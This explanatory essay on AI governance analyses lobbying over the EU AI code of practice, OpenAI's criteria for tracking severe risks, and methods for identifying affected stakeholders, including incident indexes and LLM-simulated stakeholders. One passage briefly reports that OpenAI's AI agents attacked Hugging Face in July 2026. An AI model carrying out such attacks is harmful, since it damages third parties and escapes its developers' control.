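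The final text partly answers this objection, because a company can no longer leave discrimination off its initial list. The company still decides whether the risk is systemic. The AI Office receives the company's report and could challenge its reasoning, but whether it does will depend on how many staff it has to read such reports. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

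### What the evidence shows about influence

In lobbying papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The chairs then made that change in the third draft. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't show that their lobbying caused the change.

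Even without lobbying, the chairs could have concluded that discrimination usually falls outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced capabilities. CDT's reading of Recital 110 supports the opposite conclusion, and both readings are defensible. Companies may have influenced the chairs' choice, but so may member states or the chairs' own views.

American political pressure is another possible explanation. The US government's letter against the code is unlikely to have caused the change, because it became public at the end of April, more than a month after the third draft, but the US vice-president had criticised European AI rules in February.

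Copyright is a second example. The second draft would have required companies to check whether datasets they acquired from others infringed copyright. Google and Microsoft objected, and the third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. This second match between what companies requested and what they got makes it more likely that they influenced the code.

The campaigners were looking for cases where companies won, but companies also lost some arguments. The final code requires independent outside evaluators for most new models, although a non-profit source told the campaigners that the industry had resisted outside evaluation. A place in the workshops did not guarantee success either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was reportedly on the invitation list, had objected to the choice of systemic risks since the first draft. It was still objecting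 in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

A better test would list what each group asked for across all the submissions and compare how many of each group's requests the chairs accepted. Even this could mislead, because a group that asks for small changes will get more of them than one that asks for large ones. The problem is common in this field. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) found that claims about political motives behind AI guidelines lack a robust method to support them.

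The companies' strongest influence may have come from their ability to refuse to sign the code, which is voluntary. Meta's top lobbyist said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be a waste of resources if companies refused to sign, so the drafters had to offer them enough to join. If that is right, model companies would have had considerable power even if every participant had been given equal meeting time.

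On this evidence, companies probably weakened the code, but nobody can tell by how much. The unequal access is well established, since the Commission described the separate workshops on its website.

### The participants on a power-interest grid

The power-interest grid below rates the participants using rough judgements based on the drafting history. "Interest" means active concern about the code.

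| Group | Power | Interest | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model companies | High | High | Engage closely |
| US government | High | High | Engage closely |
| EU member states with no large AI company | High | Low | Keep satisfied |
| Rights groups | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Authors | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Small firms that build on the models | Low | High | Keep informed |
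| Job applicants and benefit claimants | Low | Low | Monitor |
| General public | Low | Low | Monitor |

The drafting followed this advice fairly closely, though the AI Office may not have used a grid. Model companies had workshops, while rights groups and authors had surveys and crowded meetings, and job applicants had no meetings of their own.

The order changes if the groups are sorted by how badly a poor code could hurt them:

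| How strongly affected | Group | What it could lose | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | General public | Lives, in a large attack that AI makes possible | Up from the bottom |
| Strongly | Job applicants and benefit claimants | Work, income or a home | Up from the bottom |
| Strongly | Authors | Income from their writing | Up |
| Moderately | Small firms that build on the models | Money, if they have to run checks that model companies avoid | Little change |
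| Moderately | Large model companies | Compliance costs and delayed products | Down |
| Weakly | Rights groups | Little of their own | Down |
| Weakly | Member states and the US government | Some credibility or trade | Down |

Rights groups move down because they mostly speak for other people. They still needed to be heard, since hardly anyone else at the meetings was likely to raise the problems of people who lose jobs because of biased software. Model companies also still have a reasonable claim to be heard, because the code costs them money and they know the most about their own models.

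The general public and the job applicants start in the same box, but the code treats the risks to them differently. The four compulsory risks are mainly threats to the public at large, while discrimination, which threatens particular groups, became conditional. Governments and company executives also want to avoid a pandemic or a cyberattack on the power grid, so the public had powerful allies on those risks without having to take part in the discussions. Few powerful people expect a hiring algorithm to reject them. A group's lack of power therefore seems to matter most when nobody powerful faces the same risk.

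Heymans and Heyman describe another grid that could help here, by the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram. It sorts groups by power and how favourably society views them, instead of by power and interest. Schneider and Ingram predict that groups with a good image but little power tend to get sympathetic words and underfunded help. The third draft named discrimination as a concern but didn't require every company to assess it, which fits that prediction, although a single case can't confirm it.

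### OpenAI's five conditions

Companies also choose risks for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, has since April 2025 tracked a category of risk only if it meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is a believable route from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
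- **Net new:** people couldn't already cause this harm as easily, cheaply or widely without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody can put it right.

Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five conditions. A pass-or-fail screen like this can give a different result from a total score. Suppose a panel rates two invented risks from 1 to 5 on each condition. The first gets 5 on four conditions and 1 on the last, and the second gets 4 on all five. The first has the higher total, 21 to 20, but it fails the screen if a pass requires at least 3 on every condition.

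OpenAI included persuasion in its list of tracked risks in 2023 and removed it in 2025. It said persuasion didn't fit the new conditions and that it would address the problem by enforcing its usage rules and investigating misuse. The last condition is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because a campaign that slowly changes what voters believe does its damage over months, and opponents can respond in the meantime.

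The code's test for systemic risks is also a screen, but with different conditions:

| Condition | EU code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New with advanced AI | Essential | Essential |
| Large impact | Essential | Essential, with a minimum number of victims or dollars |
| Can spread at scale | Essential | Not a separate condition |
| Measurable | Not needed for selection | Essential |
| Fast or hard to reverse | Counts towards selection | Essential |

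Under the code, manipulation can therefore be systemic even if it works slowly and people can recover from it. That difference largely explains why the code kept manipulation and OpenAI didn't. The chairs were also interpreting a law that protects democracy and fundamental rights, and harm to these is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

There is a good case for OpenAI's last condition, because a company can watch for a slowly developing harm and respond to it, whereas a pathogen has to be stopped before anyone releases it. But this works only if somebody notices the harm, and opponents can't answer a campaign they don't know about. The code's definition of harmful manipulation specifically mentions people who can't reasonably detect that a model is influencing them.

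The measurability condition has a similar weakness. It stops a company from promising tests that don't exist, but it also excludes a grave danger until someone has a good test for it. The code reverses this order by listing manipulation first and then requiring signatories to define measurable levels for it, even if their own frameworks don't track persuasion.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has changed the five conditions since the incidents of summer 2026. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules, but it could set new thresholds or stricter safeguards and keep the same conditions. Cybersecurity already met the conditions, so the attack was a failure to contain a risk that OpenAI was tracking. It gives OpenAI little reason to reconsider persuasion, which the conditions had excluded.

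## Finding affected groups through participants, incident records and language models

Job applicants and benefit claimants had no meetings of their own while experts drafted the EU code, but they were easy to identify as affected groups. Other groups are easier to miss, such as people who never claim a benefit because they have heard about the delays. A team drafting a policy or impact assessment can look for these groups by consulting people with different experience of the system, reading records of past incidents, or asking a language model for suggestions.

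### A map of a Dutch welfare system

Some Dutch cities publish algorithm registers, lists of the software they use and the safeguards around it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied how much outsiders could learn from one city's register. It focused on the entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who qualifies.

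Eight people took part in the study, and six of them did the mapping: two municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the city) and two advisers from civil society organisations. The municipal staff attended one three-hour workshop and the other four attended another. De Troya and colleagues gave them a large printed map of the system, drawn mainly from the register, and 11 guiding questions. Participants marked what was missing, first alone and then together, and De Troya's team merged the six maps into one.

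| Group | Main additions to the map |
|---|---|
| Civil society | Ways to complain through the data protection authority, the courts, the ombudsman and the AI Act |
| Municipal staff | The aldermen who commissioned both Avola and the register, and the political bodies above them |
| Ombudsman's staff | Youth support organisations, and counsellors who help citizens |

Nearly all of these are bodies with power over the system or places to complain about it. Only the ombudsman's staff added people who help claimants day to day, although they added the least and doubted that mapping suited their work. One of them noted that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. A diagram of controls is a poor way to find out who suffers from a mistake, though it is a good way to find out who could stop one. The youth organisations are still a useful lead, because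 their inclusion suggests that young claimants may have problems of their own.

Participants also asked questions that the register did not answer. Civil society staff wanted to know who had carried out the city's risk assessments, and whether these still applied to the current version of Avola. The register recorded only that the assessments existed. When the researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment, they found no evidence of violations in it, but it also gave no error rate. The city had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

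The researchers then used the map for a safety analysis, which looks for ways each safeguard could fail. In one scenario, which drew on a concern of the ombudsman's staff, a claimant's records are out of date and Avola wrongly advises refusal. The caseworker trusts the software because it simply applies the law, and refuses the claim. In another, the city handles complaints one at a time, so nobody notices that the same error has affected many claimants. The study doesn't show that either failure has happened.

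No claimants, caseworkers or developers took part. De Troya and colleagues left out the developers because they were studying the register rather than Avola itself. That is reasonable for a study of transparency, but the company behind Avola could have answered some questions that others could only raise, such as what its incident reports contain.

Only intermediaries represented claimants. The researchers rightly argue that ombudsmen and civil society groups have the expertise to challenge a system on citizens' behalf. But an ombudsman mostly hears from people who complain, and someone who gives up after the first refusal may never contact one. The study also had only two people from each side, so it can't show whether another city's ombudsman would add the same groups.

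### People with no direct link to a system

Some people affect or are affected by AI systems without having a formal relationship with them. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, call them secondary stakeholders. Their examples include Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat to their jobs, and Reddit moderators who made more than 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms.

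The team interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers (people who contribute data to AI systems). It describes meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs, adapted from Sherry Arnstein's work on how citizens gain power over public decisions:

- **Informedness:** people know enough to decide whether to take part.
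- **Consent:** they can agree or refuse without pressure.
- **Agency:** they can influence what comes of their participation.

In this model, nobody can reach a higher rung without reaching the ones below it. Many people don't reach the first rung, because they contribute training data just by being online. Ajmani and colleagues add that a broad terms-of-service agreement can't provide real consent. Practitioners who want to do better act as brokers for the people outside, but they have no workable way to inform and ask millions of them.

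The writers and moderators could withhold something that companies needed. Benefit claimants lack that leverage, since a claimant who refuses to provide her data may lose the payment. The order of the rungs doesn't suit her very well either. She can't freely consent to the software, but a right of appeal or a seat on an advisory panel would still give her some influence. A city shouldn't put off giving claimants a say just because they can't freely consent.

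A drafting team can learn more from the interviews about why known groups lack influence than about which groups it has missed. The interviewers recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so participants already knew that AI affected them. Half were researchers or developers, who usually have far more say over AI than claimants do.

### Who appears in incident records

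Records of past incidents can include people who would not respond to a workshop invitation. *AI Harmonics* uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of controversies involving AI and algorithms. For each incident, the annotators marked the kind of harm and the stakeholder groups it affected.

Even a simple count can remind a team of groups to consider. Harms to human rights and civil liberties fell most often on vulnerable groups (40 annotations) and users (39), while artists and other content creators had 15 annotations for loss of autonomy. But the nine groups are broad and fixed in advance, so a team would have to read the incidents to find out whether "vulnerable groups" means disabled claimants or children.

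*AI Harmonics* then condenses the annotations for each kind of harm into an index. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the stakeholder groups in order, from those where harm is least severe to those where it is most severe.
2. For one kind of harm, work out the share of annotations that falls on each group.
3. Draw a line from zero. For each group in turn, move right by its share and up by one step, where a step is 1 divided by the number of groups.
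4. Measure the area under the line. A larger area means that the harm falls more heavily on groups near the top of the order.

In an invented example with three groups, businesses rank lowest, followed by workers and then benefit claimants. Of the reports about lost income, 20% concern businesses, 30% workers and 50% claimants. The line runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.33) and (0.5, 0.67) to (1, 1). The areas under its three segments are about 0.03, 0.15 and 0.42, which add up to 0.60.

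There is a shortcut that always gives the same answer: subtract 0.5 from the average rank and divide by the number of groups. Here the average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3, and (2.3 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. These are the results for three kinds of harm:

| Harm | Businesses (rank 1) | Workers (rank 2) | Claimants (rank 3) | Average rank | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 0.60 |
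| Lost privacy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Damaged reputation | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The index depends only on the groups' order and their shares. Raising the claimants' severity from 3 to 100 would not change the order, so the index would stay the same.

*AI Harmonics* presents this as a way to avoid assuming equal steps between severity levels. Raters don't have to make that assumption, but the shortcut shows that it is still built into the calculation, because an average of ranks treats every step as the same size. Lost privacy and damaged reputation tie only for that reason. If the true severities were 1, 2 and 10, lost privacy would average 2 and damaged reputation 5.5, so damaged reputation would be much worse. Lost privacy would be worse if the severities were 1, 9 and 10, with an average of 9 against 5.5.

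Some comparisons hold for any spacing between the levels. For example, lost income ranks higher than damaged reputation because it affects claimants as often (50%) and affects workers or claimants more often (80% compared with 50%). A team that knows only the order of the levels can safely report comparisons like this one and leave the others open.

### How far the incident ranking can be trusted

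*AI Harmonics* ranked political and economic harms first, with an index of 0.85. Physical and psychological harms followed at 0.73, and financial and business harms came last at 0.51. The first place depends heavily on the order of the affected groups, which the paper describes as illustrative and which puts the general public at the top, then government, then vulnerable groups. Across all possible orders, the index for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so the chosen order gives almost the highest value.

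The researchers tested other orders by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of harms hardly changed. But so few swaps leave most of the order intact. Someone who thinks that harm to vulnerable people is the worst kind, and that harm to government matters least, would have to change the order much more.

The index also measures something narrower than severity, because it assigns severity levels to groups rather than to what happened to them. A user's death therefore counts the same as a user's brief annoyance. Because the calculation uses shares, the index also ignores how common a harm is. Human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts for any group but ranked only joint sixth of the nine categories.

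Reporting bias is harder to correct. Suppose that software damages the reputations of 100 businesses and 100 claimants, as in the last row of the table. Newspapers report the harm to 50 of the businesses, which have press officers, but to only five of the claimants. Claimants then make up 9% of the reports instead of 50%, and the index falls from 0.50 to 0.23. The researchers tested the effect of missing records by deleting annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories kept their places even after 80% were deleted. In this example, however, the missing reports are mostly about claimants.

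An empty or nearly empty row is therefore ambiguous. Investors had almost no annotations, which could mean that AI rarely harms them or that their losses rarely reach the repository. If people decided not to claim a benefit, there would be no incident to annotate.

Harms that haven't happened yet are mostly missing too. Annotators could mark a harm as potential, but only in connection with a recorded incident. A pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen would have no entry until it began, so judging such risks requires forecasts like those of the Delphi panel.

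### Stakeholders from a language model

A language model can suggest groups that have neither complained nor appeared in the news. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, gave GPT-4 an example list of stakeholders for loan applications and had it produce similar lists for hiring and medical diagnosis. The model returned a large number of roles. The researchers cut these to four for each use, partly for practical reasons and partly after a pilot with 30 students:

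| Use | Stakeholders kept |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Applicant, marginalised applicant groups, developer, company |
| Diagnosis | Patient, marginalised patient groups, developer, healthcare institution |

They then used ChatGPT to write short scenarios about systems with one of five kinds of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. A total of 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science, attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list for the stakeholder in question. ChatGPT also answered every question, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

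The answers differed between the two uses in sensible ways. When developers had tested a hiring system on unbalanced data, 72% of answers named lost opportunities as a harm to applicants. When the training data for hiring left people out, 37% of answers said that the system would make marginalised groups of applicants invisible. For patients, the most common answer under every kind of bias was damage to health and well-being.

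The statistical evidence for differences between kinds of bias is weak because each scenario had only about 16 responses. Tantalaki and colleagues ran eight tests, one for each stakeholder in each use, and only the result for marginalised patient groups was clear (p = 0.001). Four others had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which met a lenient threshold of 0.10, but they call results near that threshold tentative.

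Nobody checked whether the generated list was complete, for example by showing it to recruiters, rejected applicants or patients' organisations. The students judged harms to stakeholders the researchers had already selected. Most teams would also have thought of the roles in the final list without help. The longer list might have included less obvious groups, but people had to shorten it and could easily have cut the groups they would have overlooked anyway.

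The students had some experience of the roles, since presumably all of them have been patients and many have applied for jobs. But the researchers accept that this can't replace the knowledge of people who hold the roles, especially roles in organisations. They also didn't compare the students' answers with ChatGPT's, so the study can't show whether a model could acceptably replace human judges.

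### Networks of simulated stakeholders

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had language models play the stakeholders. They tested this method on a companion chatbot. It starts with a few obvious roles, such as developers, end users and regulators. The researchers prompt a model to take each role and name others who affect the system or are affected by it. They repeat this for the new roles and merge near-duplicates until no new ones appear or they reach a set limit.

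Each role then becomes an agent that receives the risks listed by the agents linked to it and then lists its own. The best results came from a "small-world" network, in which most links join closely related roles and a few connect distant ones. Finally, the method ranks each risk by the network positions of the agents that raised it. One version gives priority to agents that act as bridges between groups. For example, if engineers and families are connected only through one parent, that parent's risks move up the list.

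The agent playing a parent described the risk that a child might rely on the chatbot so much that it held back their real social life. The agent playing a pharmacist described the risk of misread medication instructions. The agent playing a product manager described incompatibility with existing infrastructure, which raters considered much less novel.

Zhou and colleagues checked the generated risks against 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched a generated one. On the matched risks, the bridge-based ranking scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty (on a five-point scale) than a single model, and about 0.5 points higher than a group of agents without a network.

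These scores can't show that the method finds risks that people miss, because the researchers scored a generated risk only if a practitioner had already raised it. Any far-fetched risks would also have gone unscored. The over-reliance risk was also already in the research literature, as the team acknowledges.

A second test involved 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams started from a list of the practitioners' risks and six from a list the network had generated. All the teams then worked outwards from the chatbot, repeatedly asking what would happen next. The teams with the generated list found more risks, including more systemic risks and more that arise from how people and chatbots interact.

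This is better evidence, because the participants belonged to one of the affected groups and did the thinking themselves. But a larger set of risks isn't necessarily a better one. The test also provides little evidence about the quality of the generated list of stakeholders, since nobody asked real parents or pharmacists whether the agents had represented them well or which other groups were missing.

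### Whether simulation replaces consultation

The obvious objection to simulated stakeholders is that organisations will use them instead of talking to real ones. A simulated claimant costs almost nothing, is always available and can't object to how the agency uses the answers. An agency could lawfully fill in the groups and harms in its Article 27 assessment this way, without speaking to anyone. Real claimants would still be below the first rung of Ajmani and colleagues' ladder, because nobody would have told them anything.

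Zhou and colleagues reply that their tool complements participation and helps a team decide whom to approach later. This is a good reply for listing groups, because checking an irrelevant suggestion takes a few minutes, while a team that overlooks a group may not learn of the harm until it has happened. The reply is much weaker for judging how bad a harm is, because neither study shows that a model's answers match those of the people it imitates.

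Even a list used only as a starting point can influence the ideas that follow. In the trial with chatbot users, the starting list changed both the number and the kinds of risks the teams found. If a generated list omits people without internet access, for example, participants may not think of them either. A team can reduce this effect by asking people for their own ideas before showing them the model's.

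It can also require a real contact for every generated group it keeps, and mark the group as "not consulted" until someone has spoken to a member or to an organisation that knows the group well. For people who decide not to claim a benefit, that organisation could be a welfare-rights charity.
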